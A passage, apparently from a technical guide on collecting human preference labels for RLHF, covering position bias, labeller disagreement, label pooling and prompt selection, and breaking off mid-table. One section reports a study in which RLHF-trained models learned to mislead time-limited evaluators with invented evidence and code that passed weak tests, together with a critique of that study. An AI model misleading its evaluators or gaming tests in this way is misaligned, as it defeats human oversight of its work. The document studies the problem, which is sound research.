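A labeller who judges an unfinished job has to guess how it will end. In the grid-world example, clip A is better only if the vehicle goes on to reach the destination. A labeller who thinks it will get stuck in both cases has reason to prefer clip B, where it at least collected a coin. A labeller who sees the first half of a coding agent's work may prefer an ambitious design if they trust the agent to finish it, and a crude but working patch if they don't. The label doesn't show which belief the labeller held, and that belief may go out of date as the model improves. Showing the finished result removes this guesswork. Where that isn't practical, the screen can at least give every labeller the same information about what happens next.

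Labellers may also change their answers because of what they think the data is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. This may be welcome if the developer wants labellers to set standards, but it introduces error if the developer wants to know what labellers would choose for themselves.

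### Position on the screen

Features of the screen that have nothing to do with the responses can also influence labellers' choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic psychology experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and they described differences between the stockings that did not exist.

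This evidence is about stockings, and the bias may be weaker when people read two different texts. The standard precaution is still easy to take. The tool should randomize which side each response appears on and record the placement. If the newer model's response is always on the right, a bias toward the right side will look like a preference for that model.

Randomising which side each response appears on stops position from favouring either one, but labellers' position bias still makes the labels noisier. Suppose one response's true reward is 1.0 point higher, so that labellers without a position bias would choose it 73% of the time. If labellers instead choose the right-hand response four times as often as the left when the two are equally good, they would pick the better response 92% of the time when it is on the right and 40% when it is on the left, or 66% on average. A reward model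 fitted to these labels would learn a gap of about 0.66 points instead of 1.0.

Because the tool stored the positions, the developer can correct for a bias toward one side by adding a constant for the right-hand side to the Bradley–Terry formula during fitting and leaving it out when scoring responses. An auditor can also use the positions to check whether each side wins about half the time, both overall and for each labeller, as it should with random placement and enough labels. Someone who chooses the left 80% of the time over hundreds of comparisons is probably not reading the responses.

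### The reasons labellers give

Some projects ask labellers to explain their choices, partly as a check on quality. Wu tested how informative these explanations are. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. In four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

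The swap went unreported in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant chose a response explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the "morning star". The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that a labeller's fluent, confident explanation of a choice is weak evidence that they made that choice, let alone that they made it for the reason given. A reviewer who checks labels by reading the explanations could approve a dataset in which a software fault had reversed some of the labels.

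This result doesn't show that the original choices were random or careless. The swap happened after the participant had clicked, and an ordinary labelling tool would have stored that click correctly. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the change. Many did remember something of their original choice, since 34.5% of the explanations described it, while 21.0% described the swapped response. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either response, such as "Good response. I like it". Some participants may also have noticed the swap and not bothered to mention it.

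In the same experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result doesn't depend on the swaps and is more relevant to the choices themselves, since it suggests real disagreement or difficulty. Wu's other two experiments, on AI judges and on reward models fitted to deliberately reversed labels, did not involve human labellers.

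Developers can get more useful explanations from labellers by keeping both responses on the screen and asking for something specific, such as the sentence that contains an error. A reviewer can check that answer against the text without trusting the labeller's account of their own thinking.

### What labellers can check in the time they have

A labeller who can't verify a response has to judge how convincing it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of rewarding that appearance in training. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program and experienced student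 programmers had ten minutes to test it.

The researchers compared evaluators' verdicts on the model's answers before and after RLHF. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
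| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after RLHF, although the models were hardly more often correct. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The evaluators put in no less effort after RLHF, as they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs.

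RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made the mistake obvious. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The reward encouraged this because it went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose that rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program.

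There are serious doubts about whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The policy received a version cut so short that GPT-4o estimated about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither the reward models nor the policy had much chance of learning to prefer correct answers, so training could improve little besides persuasion.

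The researchers reran the setting with general chatbot preferences, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result seems to depend on the older model or other details of the setup. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

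*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate labellers who have no time to check a long document. They also say that truncating long inputs is common in RLHF software.

The two sides disagree mainly about how typical the setup was. The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF leads evaluators to accept more wrong answers, but it gives no reason to doubt that they did so after this particular training. The percentages in the table are a poor estimate of what a well-run project should expect. In the rerun, accuracy improved greatly once the models had the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, which suggests a remedy.

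Human labellers can check a response more easily with the source document on the screen, the relevant passages highlighted, enough time to read them and, as in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, a search engine. A "can't verify" button would help keep guesses out of the training data. An auditor can plant responses with known errors among the ordinary ones and measure how many of these flawed responses labellers accept at each time limit. The test needs repeating with mistakes made by the latest policy, because they may be harder to spot than those of the model it started from.

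### Screens that split responses into claims

More labelling time is expensive, so some researchers have tried to make comparison easier. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that uses GPT-4 to break two responses into short claims. For example, a sentence about an actor who has "written and directed two short films" becomes separate claims about writing and directing. The screen fades claims that seem less relevant to the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Labellers can still open the full text.

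In one test, 160 people each compared five pairs on an ordinary screen and five on the new one. The share of choices that matched the reference labels rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and the average comparison took 18 seconds longer. The gain was 6.4 points after the researchers excluded people who reported complete confidence. Some participants found the extra information distracting on simple questions.

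The reference labels came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with that dataset's labels. People who matched the reference labels more closely may have judged more accurately, or may only have judged more like the original labellers. The test also used only ten pairs, chosen to be similar in length and to need no specialist knowledge, so it provides little evidence about technical responses, where help would be most valuable.

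If three people used the ordinary screen and each matched the reference 61.6% of the time, their majority vote would match it about 67% of the time, assuming independent errors and equally difficult pairs. One person using the new screen did almost as well. Real labellers tend to make the same mistakes, so the new screen may compare better with voting than this estimate suggests.

Splitting a response doesn't show whether its claims are true, so a confident falsehood looks as credible as a fact. Shi and colleagues say the screen is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text. The screen also lets a language model influence what the labeller notices. If GPT-4 fades an important warning because it seems irrelevant, the labeller may miss it, and the reward model will learn from the resulting judgement. A developer could check for this by having some labellers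 judge the same pairs from the full text alone.

### Screens that compare groups

Another approach is to get more comparisons from each decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a screen for training simulated robots. It groups short videos of a robot's behaviour by similarity of movement and displays them as a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any videos that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Lines on the chart mark past comparisons and suggested new ones.

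One decision then produces several training pairs. Matching videos from a group of five with videos from a group of three gives 15 possible pairs, but the system samples only five, enough for every video to appear at least once. When the researchers used all possible pairs, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

In a study with expert users, group comparison yielded 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairs in the same time. Users also made fewer errors. The researchers think this is because misjudging one video matters less when the choice depends on a whole group.

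The paper's main result, a 69% improvement in the robots' final performance, comes from simulated users that had the unrealistic advantage of seeing the true rewards when choosing which groups to compare. Another simulation limited every method to the same number of preferences. Group comparison still scored higher than ordinary pairs when users chose the groups freely, though not significantly (p = 0.078), and it scored lower than pairs when an algorithm chose them. The benefit seems to come from collecting more preferences and choosing informative comparisons rather than from the grouping itself.

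Grouping also creates labels for pairs that nobody compared. If one group is better on average but contains a poor example, some of the sampled pairs will be labelled wrongly. With robots, a user can quickly see the poor example and remove it. Eight long chatbot responses would take far longer to read, and responses that look alike may differ in a single important fact. Kompatscher and colleagues did not test text, so a developer would need to measure reading time and errors before using the method for a chatbot.

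## Choosing labellers and handling unstable or conflicting answers

Labellers disagree even when they have clear instructions and a well-designed interface. InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate, unscreened group did so 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered both rates high for such a complex task. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

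### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose every pair contains one response that most people prefer, every pair is equally hard, and labellers make errors independently. If each labeller picks the common favourite with probability p, two labellers agree when both pick it or both miss it:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.84$$

About one label in six would then go against the common preference.

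Some pairs are harder to judge than others. In an extreme case, labellers might be unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the other 55%. Two labellers would still agree 72.6% of the time, but labels on the evenly split pairs would carry no information about a common preference. If errors are independent, any mix of easy and hard pairs that produces this agreement rate puts the share of labels that match the majority between 73% and 84%.

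Labellers' errors are also not independent. Two labellers who both favour the longer response will agree without either judging its quality. A high agreement rate can therefore come from a shared bias, and the 77.3% agreement in the unscreened group is not evidence that its labels were better. OpenAI screened labellers for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for the ability to spot harmful text, and neither skill necessarily makes people agree more.

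The rate also depends on whether labellers can declare a tie. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, with the option of declaring a tie. The researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who declared a tie and someone who picked an answer. When two people both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Dropping the labeller who agrees least is easy and common, but researchers can't tell from a low agreement score alone whether that person was careless or held a minority view.

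### Whom to hire

The choice of labellers can change a large share of the labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which two groups judged 209 pairs of responses, deciding whether one was better or both were equally good. Highly educated in-house labellers with several rounds of training agreed with GPT-4 64% of the time, while labellers hired from the general public agreed with it 44% of the time.

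The test doesn't show that the trained group was more accurate, because GPT-4's verdicts aren't ground truth. Training may also have taught people to judge the way a language model does. Under Coyne's distinction, closely trained labellers suit a developer that wants its own standards applied, while a representative group suits one that wants to know what the public thinks.

### Four sources of conflict

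*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many RLHF labels don't reflect genuine preferences. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question asked months apart. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, although they have no opinion. Experiments also suggest that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind.

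Conflicting labels can come from either of these, from different readings of the question, or from real differences of value.

| Source of conflict | Example | If the same person answers again | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Rating a routine greeting | The answer varies at random | Leave the item out |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about a celebrity seems balanced one day and evasive the next | The answer depends on wording and on what the person notices | Ask about each quality separately |
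| Different readings of a word | "Helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another | The answer is stable | Define the word |
| Different values | Whether a chatbot should suggest physical ways to discipline a pet | The answer is stable | Decide whose view counts, or preserve the disagreement |

Asking a labeller the same question twice can reveal that they had no opinion or improvised one. But labellers who disagree may each give stable answers, whether their values differ or they read "helpful" differently. The developer has to ask them what they took the word to mean to tell which is the cause.

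Labellers often disagree in public datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that labellers favoured different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

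| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than labelling mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask labellers to judge the pairs again, so their data can't show whether a labeller's taste for short answers is lasting or passing.

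### Whether people repeat their own choices

The *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* project included a small test of whether people repeat their own judgements. Ten people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so the results overstate how often people reversed their preference. Even so, these people were judging answers to their own questions, where firm preferences seem most likely. The researchers responded by fitting and testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

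Labellers can be much more consistent when the question is more clearly defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two responses were, and their answers were stable after a long delay, even with the order of the responses reversed. The instability in the memory project therefore probably comes partly from the question "which do you prefer?" and not only from careless labellers.

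Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both used scales running to 100. The researchers counted an inconsistency when one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to two items that an automatic text comparison rated as similar. They found inconsistencies in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms.

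Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often labellers contradict themselves. The PluriHarms cases came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so a 15-point difference could be correct. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of cases differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. For PRISM, an appendix reports inconsistencies in 55% of a much larger pool, about 44,000 pairs, selected with the same similarity threshold.

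The clearest examples are 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same prompt and response from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures, such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled view. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. They also inferred each person's state of mind mainly from the content, and assumed nobody could have a real preference about greetings.

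All of this evidence concerns ratings. A person who scores everything 30 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday may still rank two responses in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be a more direct task.

### Whether inconsistency changes the result

Random errors matter less if they cancel out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues use a second measure of inconsistency to argue that they don't cancel out in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each labeller's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random groups of that labeller's ratings. The more consistent half of labellers gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They report that removing the most inconsistent labellers flips the majority verdict on whether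 a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift caused by filtering. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The consistency measure is also questionable, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. A labeller who carefully distinguishes them may look less consistent than one who calls everything dangerous.

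The flips are also hard to interpret. In the simulation described in an appendix, the researchers drew five labellers per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with verdicts from the whole pool, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Some verdicts would change with any random half of the labellers, so isolating the effect of consistency would require a comparison with random halves.

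Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain their results, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring. They also argue that averaging can't remove errors that lean in one direction, and that a model with a separate noise level for each labeller would treat somebody with no opinion like somebody whose opinion depends on the wording. The first of these two arguments is weak, because their evidence that errors lean in one direction comes from the theme measure. The second still holds, since more labels can't help when people have no opinion to average.

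They agree that checkable rewards may make human preferences less central and that the extent of the problem in real RLHF data is unknown. More importantly, they acknowledge that they have not tested whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent labellers produces a better reward model.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Combining labels raises a further problem, even if every labeller is careful and has a settled view. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed. They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons pooled over hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.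 The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

The ranking can differ from the one that average benefit would give. Suppose there are two responses and two groups of users:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Share who choose it | 60% | 40% |
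| Average value | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The pooled choices favour A, although B does more than three times as much good on average. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in A's favour. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, a policy that started equally likely to give either response would, after training, give A about 98% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for students who need the money.

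With more than two responses, Borda count can rank them differently from majority rule. If the developer adds a response C that is worth −1 to the 60% and 1 to the 40%, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B above A even though 60% still prefer A to B. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included in the comparisons.

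The rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40% and A ranks first again. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in how a chatbot treats a political subject might misreport.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling still ranks responses by average utility when hidden differences act like the same kind of random noise on every response, as ordinary slips of judgement might. But they also prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the example, the 40% would give the same labels if B were worth 0.1 to them instead of 5.

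Repeated choices by one person could supply some of the missing information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that if a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, many comparisons by that person reveal how strongly they prefer each response. Somebody who picks B 95% of the time prefers it more strongly than somebody who picks it 55% of the time. If the dataset holds only one comparison from each anonymous person, a developer can't estimate those strengths or sort people into groups. Developers therefore have a good reason to store an anonymous labeller identifier with every comparison.

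Average utility may also be the wrong target. It requires measuring different people's gains on a common scale, and it can give great influence to a few people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Choosing between the average and the majority is a value judgement, and developers make it by default when they pool the labels.

### Repeated items, golden questions and pay

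A developer can check labellers by slipping some pairs into their work twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeller who treats a share η of items carefully and guesses on the rest. Even on careful items, the second answer is effectively a guess with probability δ. The chance that the two answers match is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ = 0.1, a labeller who is careful on 95% of items repeats their answer 93% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% repeats it 86% of the time. A check with 20 repeated pairs can't distinguish them, because chance alone typically moves the observed rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, separated by at least 20 other items, at an estimated cost of $250 on a $5,000 project. That many repeats is enough to identify a labeller who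 mostly guesses, but telling moderately careful labellers from very careful ones takes a few hundred repeats.

The model also assumes that careful people rarely change their minds. If the ten participants in the memory project were careful throughout, their 68% consistency would imply a δ of about 0.64, although counting ties as changes inflates this figure. Low consistency can therefore mean that the pairs are close. A labeller can also pass every repeat by using a shortcut, such as always picking the longer response.

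Having experts check the labels avoids that problem but costs much more. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that judging one labeller reliably would take between 100 and 500 checked labels on three public datasets, which contain many close pairs. This holds even if the checker knows how likely people are to prefer each response. A developer who can pay for that much expert time might do better to have the experts label the data.

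Golden questions are a cheaper way to check labellers. They are pairs with a clear answer, mixed in with the ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) selected the pairs that an existing reward model was most certain about. They suggest having people check the selection and using a few dozen to a hundred questions. In an experiment with 90 people, they compared golden questions with ordinary attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". Labellers who answered all the golden questions correctly were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed at least one. The gap was smaller for attention checks, which are easier to spot.

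The experiment showed that golden questions are better at identifying careless labellers. It didn't show that paying bonuses makes people more careful. Golden questions also cover only easy cases, so passing them doesn't show that a labeller has stable views on hard ones. If a reward model is used to pick the questions, its biases may affect who passes, so the human check is worth the effort.

*How Humans Help LLMs* uses a theoretical model to compare two bonus schemes for labellers. One pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, which tempts labellers to do just enough to pass, and the other pays in proportion to measured quality. The paper compares how much the developer loses under each scheme because it can't observe quality directly. Raising the number of checked labels from 100 to 400 would cut that loss to roughly a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, but only to about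 44% with a fixed bonus. These figures assume an idealised labeller, and the paper doesn't test them on real workers.

Which measure the developer uses matters at least as much as the scheme. If the developer pays for agreement with the majority, honest labellers with minority views lose money and learn to guess what others will say. Paying for self-consistency rewards labellers for following simple habits. Golden questions with undisputed answers carry less risk of either problem.

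### Weighting labels or preserving disagreement

Ghafouri and colleagues propose keeping inconsistent labellers but multiplying each person's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score. Besides reducing noise, this would make the reward model stricter about harm if consistent labellers really are stricter, as in PluriHarms. Before adopting such weights, a developer should compare the labels with and without them and decide whether the difference is an improvement. Fresh labels from people who had no part in setting the weights would make a fairer test than the weighted data.

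Another option is to have the reward model predict a range of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning does this. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the chance that people prefer response a to response b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted preference is 92%. If both are 2, it is 64%. The reward model can thus distinguish a response that everyone likes moderately from one that people love or hate.

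The team tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 data, without giving the model information about which labels concerned helpfulness and which harmlessness. The text accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that information was missing.

They then used the predicted range to make the scores more cautious. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, they measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. A standard reward model fitted to the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time using its average score, and 13.4% using a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The distributional model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2%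 for the standard model. The team tested only the reward models and did not train a policy against them.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often strongly favoured one response even when people disagreed. Their distributional models were better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A predicted distribution can show that a response is contested, but it can't show why people disagree or how strong their preferences are, because comparisons don't record strength. A cautious rule that judges each response by its least satisfied readers could also suppress useful information, such as details about the Pell Grant, which are valuable to a minority and slightly annoying to everyone else. The predicted spread is most useful for finding pairs that people should examine before the developer chooses a rule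 for handling them.

### Whether working conditions shift the labels

The same person may also judge differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could shift what labellers reward, for instance towards responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Random shifts would mostly average out, but shifts shared by many labellers under the same strain would not. Suppose half the labels come from rested labellers, who split evenly between a warm response and a plain one, and half from strained labellers, who choose the warm one 60% of the time. The pooled preference for the warm response is 55%, so the reward model learns to score it 0.2 points higher, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not remove that gap.

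The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for testing them. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot responses. To test the idea, a developer could record labellers' hours, breaks and recent exposure to disturbing material, then check whether, over a shift, their answers to repeated pairs drift in the same direction.

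## Choosing the prompts and responses to compare

Even careful, consistent labellers judge only the pairs on their screens. A developer has to pick those pairs from an endless supply, and the reward model then scores prompts and responses that nobody compared. Three collections of text are involved, and they can differ:

| Collection | InstructGPT's version |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses for fitting the reward model | About 33,000 prompts from customers and labellers, with responses mostly from models that had only been through the imitation step |
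| Prompts for training the policy | About 31,000 prompts from customers alone, with responses from the policy as it changed |
| Prompts that users send after release | Whatever those users decide to ask |

Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts and responses a reward model was trained on and those it later scores. The prompts can shift while the responses stay similar, as when a chatbot gains many users who write code. Reinforcement learning shifts the responses in every run, even when the prompts stay the same.

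### InstructGPT's prompts

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models, and used none from products that customers had built. People rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at that time, so labellers wrote the first ones. The team kept at most 200 prompts per customer and put each customer's prompts entirely into the training, validation or test data. The test therefore measured performance on new customers, but they were still Playground users.

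Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. Closed questions, which ask about a text supplied in the prompt, made up 2.6%. If the same shares held for all 33,000 prompts, the data included about 15,000 requests to generate text and fewer than 900 closed questions. Over 96% of the dataset was in English.

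The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two compilations of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, and tested the results on customers' prompts. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a common baseline, while the T0 and FLAN models won 26.8% and 29.8%. Those two models had no training on human preferences, so the difference in prompts explains only part of the gap. InstructGPT also sometimes followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its training data contained few examples of either. A model may therefore still do well on types of prompts that are rare in its training data, but the developer has little evidence about whether it will.

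### How the mix changes measured accuracy

A reward model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. Take an invented reward model that picks the preferred response 75% of the time on general prompts and 50% of the time on long coding prompts. If 85% of the test prompts are general, its accuracy is

$$0.85\times 75\%+0.15\times 50\%\approx 71\%$$

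If half the prompts are about coding, the same reward model has an accuracy of 62.5%. Nothing about it has changed.

The average also hides the reward model's failure on long coding prompts, where it does no better than chance. It still scores every response to those prompts, and training will push the policy towards whatever scores well. A developer who saw 71% and then trained on an even mix would be optimising a meaningless score on half the prompts.

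An auditor should ask for accuracy on each kind of prompt, then reweight the average to match the mix of prompts in policy training and the mix expected in use. Small categories need extra test data. If coding makes up 15% of a test of 1,000 comparisons, it has only 150, and chance alone would typically move an accuracy of 50% by about 4 percentage points. Reweighting can't help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. It also doesn't show whether rewording a prompt changes the scores, which needs a separate test.

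### When the training prompts don't match

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured how a mismatch affects the policy. They trained the same starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3, against 17 reward models, always using prompts from Tülu's own preference data. Some reward models had learned from that data, while others had learned only from a dataset called Skywork. The reward models also started from different language models. The table leaves out three reward models that scored very poorly on the benchmark.

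| Reward model | Number | Score on the reward-model benchmark | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, data included Tülu's prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before training. Reward models trained without Tülu's prompts improved it less than the others did, even though they beat most of them on the benchmark. Adding Skywork data to Tülu's did no visible harm, since the three reward models trained on both produced policies that averaged between 59.8 and 60.4. The shortfall seems to come from leaving out the prompts used in policy training, which a developer can avoid by labelling a sample of them.

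The evidence for this is thin, because only two reward models lacked Tülu's prompts. The two datasets also differ in their responses and labels, and Tülu's dataset included responses from the policy being trained. The starting language model made a bigger difference than the data. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family of language models, but they didn't test whether this bias caused the gap.

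### How open projects choose prompts

Open projects since 2025 have mostly assembled their prompts from public datasets. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.25 million prompts. Most came from public collections and a smaller share from real chat users, and the set was kept separate from the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 40% real user traffic, 30% synthetic prompts, 20% prompts of gradually rising difficulty and 10% adversarial ones. It presents this mix as a default but reports no test of it, so developers should treat the percentages as a starting point.

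More prompts don't necessarily help. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding 5 million prompts to an original 1 million did not improve the policy. About 90% of the new prompts already received a reward above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggested that the policy had little left to learn from them. The researchers then normalised the scores within each domain and selected prompts with low rewards. They normalised first because domains such as mathematics and creative writing may have quite different score ranges.

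A low score can mean that the policy answers badly, that the reward model can't judge the answer, or, with a Bradley–Terry model, that the constant added to all scores for that prompt is low. Normalising by domain removes differences between domains but not between prompts in the same domain. Before training on the low-scoring prompts, a developer could have people read a sample of the responses to see how many are actually poor.

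### Rufus-Air's three prompt sets

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, report a case where the reward model couldn't judge the prompts. The team, at Amazon, trained an open 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages and put RLHF last to limit how long the policy could exploit a learned reward. They looked for prompts to use with an existing reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

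They considered three public preference datasets: HelpSteer3, Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF data, and votes from the Arena website. They dropped examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, then scored the remaining preferred and rejected responses.

| Dataset | Examples before filtering | After | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
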